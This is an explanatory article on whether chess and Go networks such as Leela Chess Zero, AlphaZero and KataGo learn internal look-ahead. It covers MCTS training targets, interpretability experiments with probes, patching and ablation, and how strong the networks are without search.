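# Learned Look-Ahead in Chess and Go Networks

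## What are policy and value networks, and what would looking ahead mean inside one?

Computers have long played chess by search. The program tries a move, then the replies to it, then the answers to those replies, and compares the positions at the end of each line. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, worked this way. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which still search but rely on a neural network that learned to judge positions from games the program played against itself. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer-built open-source chess program, follows the same design. The network in such a program still plays strongly when it chooses moves without search. One possible explanation is learned look-ahead, meaning that the network may have learned during training to work out future moves internally, although nobody programmed it to do so.

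The other possibility is that the network recognises kinds of position and recalls what usually works in them. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) explains the difference between searching and judging at a glance with the Greek gift, a well-known bishop sacrifice. White's bishop takes the pawn on h7, the king takes the bishop, and a knight gives check from g5. Without any search, the starting position looks almost level, perhaps a little better for White, but a search of Black's replies shows that White gives mate or wins material in all of them. A club player who has seen the sacrifice before may well play it after one look at the position. Since a player can find the same move by calculation or from memory, a network's choice of move cannot show which of the two it uses.

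### The two outputs, and the search that uses them

The network takes in a position, written as numbers, and returns two things. Its policy output gives each legal move a probability, and its value output predicts the result of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero, write this as

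(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position, θ stands for the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), **p** is the list of move probabilities, and v is the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with a draw at 0. Leela gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss instead of the single number v. Early versions of AlphaGo had one network for each job, as DeepMind (2017) recalled when it announced their merger. The later programs have one shared body of layers with two small end pieces, or heads. "Policy network" and "value network" now usually mean one of these heads together with the body behind it.

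A forward pass runs a position through the network once. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those it receives, and the heads turn the last activations into probabilities and a prediction. No activations return to an earlier layer, and the network does the same amount of arithmetic for a dead-drawn endgame as for a position with a forced mate. This limits what it could compute internally, because when each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, all the steps have to fit into the available layers.

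When the full engine plays, it makes many forward passes for each move and organises them by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). For every move a from every position s in its tree, the program keeps three numbers:

- P(s,a), the probability that the policy output gave the move;
- N(s,a), the number of times the search has gone down that move;
- Q(s,a), the average of the values found beyond it.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, describes one round of the search, called a simulation. From the position on the board, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)), until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The network evaluates that position in one forward pass, producing move probabilities and a value. The program stores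 the probabilities as P for the moves from that position and uses the value to update the averages Q along the path.

U is higher for moves the policy favors and falls as the search visits them. Suppose the policy gives one move 60% and another 20%, and the search has tried the first five times and the second not at all. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, U is 0.6/6 = 0.1 for the first and 0.2/1 = 0.2 for the second. The search therefore tries the second move next, unless the first has a high enough average value to make up the difference. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training, and in matches it played the move with the most visits. The policy and value outputs greatly reduce the amount of searching needed. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat.

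The question of learned look-ahead concerns the raw network, without the surrounding search. It gets one forward pass per position, and the simplest way to play with it is to choose the move with the highest probability. (A program could also try each legal move and compare the values of the resulting positions, but that is already a small search outside the network.) Silver and colleagues entered a raw network in their AlphaGo Zero tournament and described it as playing "without using any lookahead". That is true of the program around the network, but it leaves open whether the network itself looks ahead between its first layer and its last. Training slightly complicates that question, because the policy output learns to imitate the moves that the tree search preferred.

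### Convolutional networks and Leela's transformer

The Go networks studied here are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer computes new numbers for each point on the board from the old numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours, using the same rule everywhere. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, AlphaZero's network has an initial convolutional layer followed by 19 blocks of two convolutional layers each, all using three-by-three patches. Silver and colleagues thought this design suited Go naturally because the rules are the same all over the board and depend on which points are adjacent. They thought it suited chess less well because a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns only move forward.

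In such a network, information needs more layers to travel farther across the board. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), an account by Leela's developers, points out that information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1, at the opposite corner. On a 19-by-19 Go board, crossing from corner to corner takes eighteen. AlphaGo Zero came in two sizes, with 39 or 79 layers in the main body, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). That is enough for information to cross the board, but little else can happen to it in the layers that carry it. This matters for ladders, chases in Go that can run from one side of the board to the other.

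Leela's older networks were convolutional too, and their developers blamed that design when the networks missed ideas involving distant squares. They switched to a transformer, the architecture behind language models. A transformer works on a list of items called tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. The squares exchange information through attention heads. For each square, a head computes 64 weights, which set how much information that square receives from each square on the board, including itself. Information from h8 can therefore reach a1 within a single layer.

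Most of what follows about chess concerns the version of this network studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). It has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads, and about 109 million parameters. It represents each square as a list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Each of the 360 heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, so one forward pass involves about 1.5 million. Some chess geometry is built in, because the input encodes which squares a piece of some type could reach from each square in one move. Leela also adds a term computed from the whole board to its attention weights, so two distant squares can be strongly linked in an open position and weakly linked in a blocked one.

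The original network took the last eight positions of the game as input. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly so that it no longer depended on the earlier ones, because their experiments involve small changes to a position and it would have been hard to invent a believable history for each changed position. The retrained network was as strong as the original.

The policy head matters most for the question of future moves. From the final numbers on each square it computes two lists, one describing the square as a place to move from (the source square) and one describing it as a place to land on (the target square). The score of a move from square i to square j is the product of the two:

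score(i → j) = source_i · target_j

The head discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each move's probability proportional to e raised to its score. A move's score depends only on the final activations of two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, and they looked for it there. More recently, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reported a kind of parallel reasoning in Leela that would fit this policy head.

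"Leela" here always means Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess. Leela Zero is a different program that plays Go and has a convolutional network, so results about one do not automatically apply to the other.

### One knight move and three explanations

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their work with a puzzle in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving the rook from d4 to h4.

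The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides. In this puzzle it has three moves: knight to g6, pawn takes on g6, rook to h4. A "move" here is one turn by one player, which chess players would call a half-move, so White plays the 1st and 3rd moves and Black plays the 2nd. The 1st and 2nd moves share the target square g6, and the 3rd has the target square h4. The knight move is the only winning first move, so playing the rook to h4 at once does not win. The knight sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move two turns later, so this is a good position for studying how a network came to give the knight move a high probability.

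The network might have chosen the knight move through motif recall. It was trained on a vast number of positions, and in many that resembled this one, with a knight and a rook within reach of the enemy king, a similar sacrifice was right. That resemblance alone would raise the knight move's score, and nothing in the computation would represent the rook landing on h4 after the pawn captures. Jenner and colleagues give a simpler example, the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to play it purely from its shape on the board.

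Look-ahead also requires some activations to represent the rook's later move to h4, and the network has to use them in choosing the knight move now. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that he and his colleagues would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network but settled for this broader notion. Under it, a network might start from the attractive mate on h4 and find the move that prepares it, or it might start from the knight move and find the best continuation. Jenner said that their experiments do not show which one the network does.

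Internal search is the even stronger claim that the network follows several lines of play and compares how they turn out. For example, it would compare the knight sacrifice that leads to mate with a quieter move and its continuation, and prefer the sacrifice because that line ends better. One way to test this is to interfere with the mate on h4 and see whether the network switches to a different first move that leads to a different mate. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line per puzzle and say they did not test for comparison between lines. Even if one accepts all their results, they support look-ahead but leave internal search undecided.

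Recall and look-ahead are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. The rook's path to h4 is already on the board, so a stored pattern might well include it. If an experiment shows that the activations on h4 affect the choice of the knight move, someone who favors motif recall can reply that h4 is part of the motif. The experimenter then has to show that h4 matters *because* the third move lands there. Different positions may also need different explanations. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they chose difficult tactical puzzles because look-ahead seemed most likely to be useful in them.

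### Probes, patching, ablation and log odds

Researchers can read every activation in a network, but these numbers are unlabeled. Most of the work is finding out what they represent and whether they affect the output.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For the knight puzzle, the probe would receive Leela's activations from a single forward pass on the starting position and would have to predict the target square of the 3rd move, h4. If it succeeds on puzzles it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. However, the probe might be working out the move itself, so Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters to see how well it does without a trained network. A probe cannot show that the network uses the information. Jenner told Filan that with the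 probe alone he would be "pretty worried" about claims about the mechanism.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The experimenter takes the original position and a slightly altered one, for example with an extra pawn that spoils the knight sacrifice, and runs the network on both. The experimenter then runs the original again, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the knight move drops, that square held information at that layer which the network needed and which the alteration had changed. A crude alteration changes activations everywhere, so patching reveals little. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for alterations that ruin the best move for Leela while hardly affecting a much smaller and weaker network. Patching shows where necessary information is but not what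 it is, so reading it as "the rook will land on h4" takes a further argument.

In an ablation, the experimenter sets part of the network's computation to zero, such as the whole output of an attention head or a single attention weight. For instance, zeroing the weight with which g6 draws on h4 in one head stops that head from moving information directly from h4 to g6, and leaves its other 4,095 weights alone. This makes ablation good for testing whether the network relies on information moving between particular squares, while patching a square tests whether it relies on the information stored there. But almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, so the size of the harm means little without a comparison to similar ablations elsewhere. A harmless ablation is not conclusive either, since the same information may travel by another route.

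Researchers measure the effect of such interventions by the change in the log odds of the correct move. A move with probability p has log odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. In one of their patching experiments, Jenner and colleagues found an average fall of 1.88. A fall of that size takes a move from 50% to about 13%, since 1 / (1 + e^1.88) is about 0.13. It takes a move from 90% to 58%, and from 99% only to 94%. The intervention lowers the move's score relative to the alternatives by the same amount in each case, but the last change would look trivial in percentages. An average in log odds can also hide how uneven the effects are. Jenner told Filan that the effects were often large where they appeared, and that in some puzzles there was basically none.

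## How does training on search results change the network?

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters and uses no human games in training. It improves because a tree search that uses the network usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and the improved network then guides the next round of searches.

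### One round of self-play and training

The program plays a game against itself and searches before each move, choosing its path through the tree by the average value Q(s,a) plus the bonus U(s,a). Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, give the bonus in full:

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum counts the visits to all moves from s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Visits to other moves slowly raise a move's bonus through the square root. At first, the prior P largely determines which moves the search visits. After a few hundred visits to a move, its bonus is small, and whether the search keeps choosing it depends mainly on Q.

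When the simulations are finished, the program keeps only the visit counts of the moves from the position on the board. It turns them into probabilities:

π(a|s) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ)

This distribution π is the search-improved target. If the temperature τ is 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and a lower temperature gives more weight to the most-visited move. The program draws a move from π, plays it, and searches again from the new position. After the game, it labels every position with the result z, from the perspective of the player to move.

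Training then runs the network on stored positions and adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

ℓ = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a|s) · ln p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the value loss, the squared difference between the predicted result and the real one. The second is the policy loss, a cross-entropy that is large when the network gives little probability to moves the search visited often. The last term penalizes large parameters, and λ sets its weight.

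The updated network guides the next games, though programs differ in how they switch to it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program in which a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one before it took over self-play. KataGo drew its training positions from a window of recent games, which grew from 250,000 positions to about 22 million.

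### Three moves and 800 visits

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the policy ranks B highest. After 800 visits across the three moves, the search ranks A highest.

| Move | Prior p | Visits | Target π | π − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 600 | 0.75 | +0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | 150 | 0.1875 | −0.3125 |
| C | 0.30 | 50 | 0.0625 | −0.2375 |

The differences in average value between the moves can be estimated from the visit counts. Each simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U, so the three sums end up roughly equal. With c = 1, the final bonuses (U) are about 0.01 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.17 for C, so A's average value (Q) must be about 0.08 higher than B's and 0.16 higher than C's. These differences are modest on a scale from −1 to +1, but over hundreds of simulations they were enough to overturn the policy's preference.

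Before training, the cross-entropy is

−(0.75 ln 0.2 + 0.1875 ln 0.5 + 0.0625 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.41.

The cross-entropy is lowest, at about 0.70, when the network's probabilities equal the target. It cannot reach zero because the target spreads its probability over several moves.

Because the policy head uses a softmax, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each move's score is p − π. Training moves the scores against this slope, so it raises A's score in proportion to 0.55 and lowers B's and C's in proportion to 0.3125 and 0.2375. If the scores changed by those amounts, the probabilities would become 0.365, 0.385 and 0.249, and the cross-entropy would fall to about 1.02. A real training step changes the scores much less. It also changes parameters that the network uses for every position, so learning to prefer A here changes move probabilities in other positions too.

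A separate loss term trains the value output to predict the game's result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the value loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the prediction.

### Why the target is usually better than the prior

The search lets the network correct its own mistakes. A position that is hard to judge now may be easy to judge three moves later, once pieces have been traded or the king has been checkmated. The search applies the network to those later positions, and where a line reaches the end of the game, it uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. Silver and colleagues described MCTS in AlphaGo Zero as a policy improvement operator, meaning that it takes in a policy and returns a stronger one. The idea comes from policy iteration, an older method that repeatedly improves a policy by choosing the action that looks best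 one step ahead. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that AlphaZero replaces that single step with a search over many steps.

Anthony, Tian and Barber published much the same loop a few months before AlphaGo Zero, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called it expert iteration. The search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. The trained network then helps to make the search stronger. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

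The first expert used by Anthony and colleagues judged positions without a network, by playing random moves to the end of the game, and ran 10,000 simulations for each move. They trained one apprentice to predict only the expert's chosen move and another to match the whole distribution of visits. After 100,000 positions, both predicted the expert's choice about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to scoring about 57% against the first. The visit counts showed when two moves were nearly as good as each other, so the second apprentice could accept mistakes there and concentrate on decisions that mattered.

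With another 300,000 positions, the second apprentice gained 120 Elo. It then won 87 of 162 games against the expert. Given so few games, the two were about equally strong, although the expert ran 10,000 simulations for each move and the apprentice made a single forward pass. When Anthony and colleagues put the network back into the search, the combination won 97% of games against the original expert. Doubling the number of simulations without a network gave a win rate of only 56%.

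The apprentice could match its teacher's strength by averaging away some of the teacher's mistakes, which is a simpler explanation than learning to search internally. Random playouts make different mistakes in different positions, and the network learns from hundreds of thousands of searches. It would not need to work out any of the lines that the teacher explored.

The selection rule also explains how far a target can move from the prior. If Q + U ends up at roughly the same level α for every move, rearranging the formula gives

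N(s,a) / N ≈ (c / √N) · P(s,a) / (α − Q(s,a)),

where N is the total number of visits. If all the moves have the same value, each move's share of visits is just its prior, and training teaches the policy nothing new. When the values differ, the better moves gain probability. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) makes this connection precise by showing that the visit distribution approximates the solution of an optimisation problem. The problem is to find the distribution y that maximises

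Σ_a y(a) Q(s,a) − w · Σ_a P(s,a) ln(P(s,a) / y(a)).

The first part rewards putting probability on moves with high values, and the second, the regularisation, penalises departing from the prior. The formula for the visits gives the regularisation a weight w of about c/√N. This weight falls as the search gets longer, so a long search can depart further from the prior than a short one.

Wu noticed while working on KataGo that a search that is too short usually stays close to the prior, so the policy hardly improves. But short searches let the program finish more games, which helps the value network because it gets only one result from each game. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a quarter of its turns, with a limit of 600 and later 1,000 positions, and a quick search on the rest, with a limit of 100 and later 200. It trained only on the turns with a full search.

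A short search can make the policy worse. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, point out that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy when it does not visit every move from the current position. For example, if a policy gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and only the third wins, a search with two simulations tries the first two moves and the target for the winning move is zero. Training on that target would push the winning move's probability from 25% toward zero. Their version chooses which moves to try by sampling without replacement, and it trains on a target designed to improve the policy instead of on visit counts. It matched the state of the art in Go and chess and did much better than earlier programs when it had only a few simulations.

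The problem is milder in chess, where the search runs 800 simulations and there are a few dozen legal moves. But the values in the search come from the network and can be wrong in the same way across a whole branch, so we can say only that the target is usually better.

### How KataGo removes exploration from the target

Self-play needs some deliberate variety, or the program would never discover that a move it dislikes is good. AlphaZero and KataGo both mix random noise into the priors of the moves from the current position. In KataGo the noise makes up a quarter of the prior. Wu found that even this could be too little, because a good move might look bad on its first visit and never get a second. KataGo therefore guarantees every move that has received a visit at least

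√(2 · P · N)

visits, where P is the move's noisy prior and N is the total so far. A move with a prior of 1% gets at least √(2 × 0.01 × 800) = 4 visits out of 800.

Most of these extra moves are bad, but AlphaZero's rule would still train the policy to predict them. KataGo removes them after the search, a step Wu calls policy target pruning. It subtracts visits from every move except the most visited one, up to the number it had guaranteed each move, but stops before a move's Q + U would reach that of the most visited move. If a move has only one visit left, KataGo removes that too. Moves that the search found to be good keep their visits, because the selection rule would have made those visits without the guarantee.

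Wu compared a network trained with guaranteed visits and pruning to one trained with neither. The network trained with both gave less probability to many bad moves near the edges of the Go board. A policy network can therefore give some probability to poor moves because of how the search that trained it explored, even if no line of play justifies them.

### What the loss does not specify

A search may examine thousands of positions, but the policy learns only from the final distribution over moves, which leaves out the lines of play that led to the decision. Anthony and colleagues noted that a vector of well under a kilobyte could summarise each search, which made it easy to spread the work over many computers. Two networks that output the same probabilities and value have the same policy and value losses, whether they reached those outputs by following a line of play or by recognising a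 familiar shape.

The knight sacrifice on g6, where a pawn takes the knight and the rook then mates on h4, shows how recall could develop from search. Early in training, a search might find the mate only when it starts from the position after the capture. Training on games that reach such positions leads the value network to rate them as won for White. Later, a search from the original position needs to go only as far as the capture, because the value network already rates the resulting position as a win. The search then visits the knight move often, and the policy learns to play it. The loss never required the policy to represent the rook landing on h4, though a network could still learn to do so if that helped it predict when the sacrifice works.

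Training on search results pushes the network somewhat toward look-ahead. Adding one pawn can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder, and a network that has learned only the general pattern will get one of the two positions wrong. Following the line of play would get both right. The network could also learn a more detailed pattern that includes the extra pawn, which may be easier if such positions are rare or if the line is too long for the available layers. Either solution lowers the loss if it predicts the search results well.

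Wu gave KataGo's network an additional output to predict the opponent's reply on the next turn, with a weight of 0.15 in the loss. AlphaZero's loss has no such term. KataGo never uses this prediction to choose a move, but training on it made learning somewhat more efficient. It would therefore be unsurprising to find the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, in KataGo's activations.

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to fit the results of another network's searches, using games that an earlier model had played with search. It too could fit them through recall or look-ahead. The same is true of chess networks trained on the evaluations of Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search.

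Researchers have observed a Hex network acquiring knowledge from the search. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined an AlphaZero program at 21 stages of its training on a nine-by-nine board. One test used the bridge, a pattern of two stones of the same color with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can take the other and connect the stones. For each such pattern, the researchers built 100 positions in which the player wins by responding correctly and loses otherwise.

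The program improved on these tests about halfway through training, and it passed them with MCTS before the policy network could pass them alone. By the end, the policy network had learned the patterns. Lovering and colleagues remark that the order could have been reversed, because the network might have learned a pattern from value prediction before the search used it. The order they found is consistent with the network learning from search, but it is little evidence about look-ahead, because a network can memorise the correct answer to an attack on a bridge. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that one rule, to interrupt a chain that is about to win, would cover all their tests of this kind.

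### What is left when the search is removed

In Go, a policy trained on search results does not fully absorb what the search does, and removing the search makes the program much weaker. According to *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), AlphaGo Zero's results show a gap of about 2,000 Elo between the program with search and the same network's policy output alone. A gap can appear even in a small game. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained AlphaZero on ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe with 25 simulations per move. With search, the program quickly learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but its performance dropped considerably when Grupen repeated the games without search.

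The way the network chose its moves explains part of that drop. Grupen drew each move at random from the policy's probabilities, whereas Anthony and colleagues had their Hex network play its most probable move. A policy that gives the right move a 90% probability each time will still make at least one mistake in about a third of games with four such decisions. The result therefore shows that the policy gave some probability to wrong moves, but not how often its most probable move was wrong.

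Grupen's explanation is that search acts as a crutch, because the program can play well with a network that generalises badly. This is plausible for positions that the search keeps the program from reaching, since the network gets little or no training on them. It is less convincing for positions that come up in training, because the loss penalises every difference between the policy and the target, including errors that a search could repair.

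Grupen and colleagues also found that in some Tic-Tac-Toe positions, the same program's policy picked a winning move while its value output predicted a loss. They checked every legal position and found the largest value errors in those that training had rarely or never visited. The training loss allows such contradictions because it scores the two outputs separately. The contradictions are also some evidence against any claim that this network worked out a winning line and used it for both outputs, at least in those positions. However, these networks were very small, and the evidence does not apply to Leela.

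Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment. To measure it, they first turn the values of the positions after each legal move into a second policy:

π_v(a|s) = e^{v(s′_a)} / Σ_b e^{v(s′_b)}

Here s′_a is the position after move a. They then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the ordinary policy and π_v. They define the ordinary policy as the distribution of visits after MCTS, so it includes search.

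For positions near the end of the game, Grupen and colleagues found an average divergence of 1.41 in Tic-Tac-Toe on a four-by-four board and 0.975 in Connect Four. These averages describe difficult cases, because the researchers reached the positions by making the program play its least favored moves and kept those where the value output was badly wrong. The divergence also cannot reach zero when the search puts all its probability on one move. If one move wins, four lose, and the value output is exactly right about all five, π_v still gives the winning move only 65%, and the divergence from a policy that gives that move 100% is 0.43.

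Search does not guarantee perfect play either. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and compared its moves with those of an exact solver. In 60 games of self-play, 78.5% of the moves were optimal, but every game contained at least one mistake, and on average the first came within the first two moves. In 56 positions reached by random play, AlphaZero found an optimal move in 33. Kong and colleagues describe their self-play throughout as guided by MCTS, so search was very probably on in the 60 games. They report no separate test of the raw network, so their figures measure the network and search together.

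Mistakes by the searching program also enter the training data. In 117 of 814 positions that were lost with perfect play, the player to move went on to win because the opponent failed to take advantage. A value network trained on such games would learn to rate these positions as good. When Kong and colleagues added a term to the loss that directly rewarded the solver's moves, the share of optimal moves rose to 84.9% and the first mistake came four or five moves later, but there were still no perfect games. Each training run used only 14,000 self-play games, compared with 7.5 million in the Connect Four experiments of Grupen and colleagues, so longer training might have removed many of the errors.

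## How strong are the networks without search, and does accuracy fall as forced lines lengthen?

The strongest chess networks play at about grandmaster level against people in fast games without using tree search. Adding search still makes them several hundred Elo points stronger, and without it they solve a smaller share of puzzles as the solutions get longer. A network that could work out long lines internally should gain less from search and lose less accuracy on longer puzzles, so both measurements are evidence about learned look-ahead.

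### Ratings and the pools they come from

Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%. Only differences between players in the same pool have a meaning, because adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

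AlphaGo Zero is rated about 2,000 Elo points above its raw network, so under the Elo formula the raw network would score about one point in 100,000 games against the full program. The gap is smaller in chess, although the searches differed in size and the many draws in chess keep ratings closer together.

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess, a free chess website, using only its policy output. This rating is hard to interpret because Lichess ratings depend heavily on whether the opponents are people or other programs. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings for one network under both conditions. It reached 2895 in blitz games against people and 2299 against mostly bots.

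### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of Stockfish's search a transformer could learn to approximate. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and removed repeated positions, which left about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion examples, each with a position, a move and a win percentage, and would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

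They divided the win percentages into 128 equal ranges and trained networks of 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the right range. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest expected win percentage. This takes more computation than a raw network's single forward pass, but the network never receives the position after the move. It has to predict the win percentage from the current position and the name of the move.

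The main test was 10,000 Lichess puzzles with difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. The three networks solved 88.9%, 94.5% and 95.4%, with the largest doing best. At every difficulty level, Stockfish ranked first, followed by Leela and AlphaZero with search, and then the 270-million-parameter network, which came close to AlphaZero.

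Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. In a second test on positions from 1,000 ordinary games, 14.7% of positions did, most of them from the opening. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain the results and that the network learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The first conclusion is sound if memorisation means storing whole positions, but a new position can still contain a familiar pattern, so these figures do not rule out that the network recalls patterns it saw in training.

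The smallest network's rating against bots on Lichess was 2054 at ordinary chess but 1539 at Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order. The drop of about 500 points shows that the network depended on features of ordinary positions. It doesn't rule out look-ahead, because a player who calculates still has to judge the position at the end of each line, and those positions were unfamiliar too.

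Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. On a smaller set of 1,000 puzzles, the 2-layer network solved 54.7%, the 4-layer network 40.5%, the 8-layer network 79.5%, the 16-layer network 81.3% and the 32-layer network 79.5%. They suggest that a transformer might carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers, so more layers would allow a longer calculation. The large gain between 4 and 8 layers is consistent with this, but recognising complicated patterns may also need several layers. The 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one, which suggests that some of the differences come from how well each training run went.

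The rating of 2895 comes from 174 blitz games in which the network had occasional help from Stockfish. The training data gave every forced mate a win percentage of 100%, so nothing in training favored a mate in three over a mate in five. The network sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game. Stockfish therefore chose among the network's top five moves whenever the network predicted a win percentage above 99% for all five and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning. This would help the network convert winning positions but not reach them.

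Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap of almost 600 points between the two ratings. First, people tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on. Second, people and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Third, bots punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong players who examined the games found that a single tactical blunder could explain most of the losses to bots.

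In one game, the network made an error that a short search could have corrected. Playing Black, it strongly favored capturing on b4 with a rook and evaluated the position as better for Black. Stockfish preferred a different move and evaluated the position as better for White. Two moves later, after the rook had captured and White had replied, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's.

### From one forward pass to 400 simulations

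Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. It included AlphaZero and a large convolutional Leela network, each in three versions. The first played the policy's most probable move, the second compared the values of the positions after every legal move, and the third ran MCTS with 400 simulations. Each entry gives the Elo rating, then the share of the 10,000 puzzles solved.

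| Program | Policy, one forward pass | Value, one pass per legal move | MCTS, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777; 56.1% | 1992; 82.0% | 2470; 95.6% |
| Leela (convolutional) | 2292; 88.6% | 2418; 95.9% | 2858; 99.6% |

In the same tournament, the 270-million-parameter transformer was rated 2299, about 400 points below its teacher, Stockfish, which was rated 2711 with 50 milliseconds per legal move. The transformer's rating against bots on Lichess set the scale, so these numbers have no simple relation to the ratings of human players.

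Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points and Leela's by 566, so Leela's raw network would score about 4% against the version with 400 simulations. Looking one move ahead and comparing values accounted for 215 of AlphaZero's points and 126 of Leela's. On the puzzles, Leela's failure rate fell from 11.4% to 4.1% with this one-move search and to 0.4% with MCTS. The policy network therefore misses a good deal that the same network can find by evaluating the positions that follow.

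The policy's disadvantage may come partly from its training. Ruoss and colleagues found that, with the same number of training examples, networks trained to predict win percentages were about 250 Elo points stronger than one trained to predict Stockfish's best move. They suspect that the best move alone gives the network too little information, and that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. Leela's policy was trained on such distributions, improved by search, but still did worse than its value output.

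Leela Chess Zero's developers replied with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), which tested their networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800 and took the other results from DeepMind's published chart. Their latest networks did considerably better than the 270-million-parameter transformer when both chose moves by value. BT4, a newer and wider Leela transformer than the one Jenner and colleagues studied, did better even with its policy alone. This is good evidence that Leela's networks are competitive, but weak evidence for the exact size of their lead, because the two sides did not use the same puzzles.

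BT4's raw policy is 270 Elo stronger than that of Leela's best convolutional network, according to Lc0, and BT4 uses fewer parameters and less computation. Lin and colleagues had BT4 play five games without search against a person rated above 2100, and it won all five.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in a controlled comparison. Its 191-million-parameter Leela network learned from games in which an earlier transformer had searched 600 positions per move. The network's policy was rated 2374 and its value output 2466, each with an uncertainty of about 37 points, on a scale that fixed the 270-million-parameter transformer at its old rating of 2299. A single pass of the new policy network therefore probably plays better than the 270-million-parameter transformer does after evaluating every legal move, using about one fifty-sixth of the arithmetic.

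The new policy nevertheless solved slightly fewer puzzles, 93.5% compared with 94.2%. Playing strength and tactical accuracy are related, but one can rise while the other falls, because games also reward good judgment in quiet positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), an earlier report on the same architecture, gives an example in which a network finds the only move that reaches a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break down. The network correctly evaluates the position as drawn. Looking a few moves ahead would not reveal the draw, because the stronger side still has its extra material at the end of every short line. Recognition is the more natural explanation, and some of a raw network's strength must come from such judgments.

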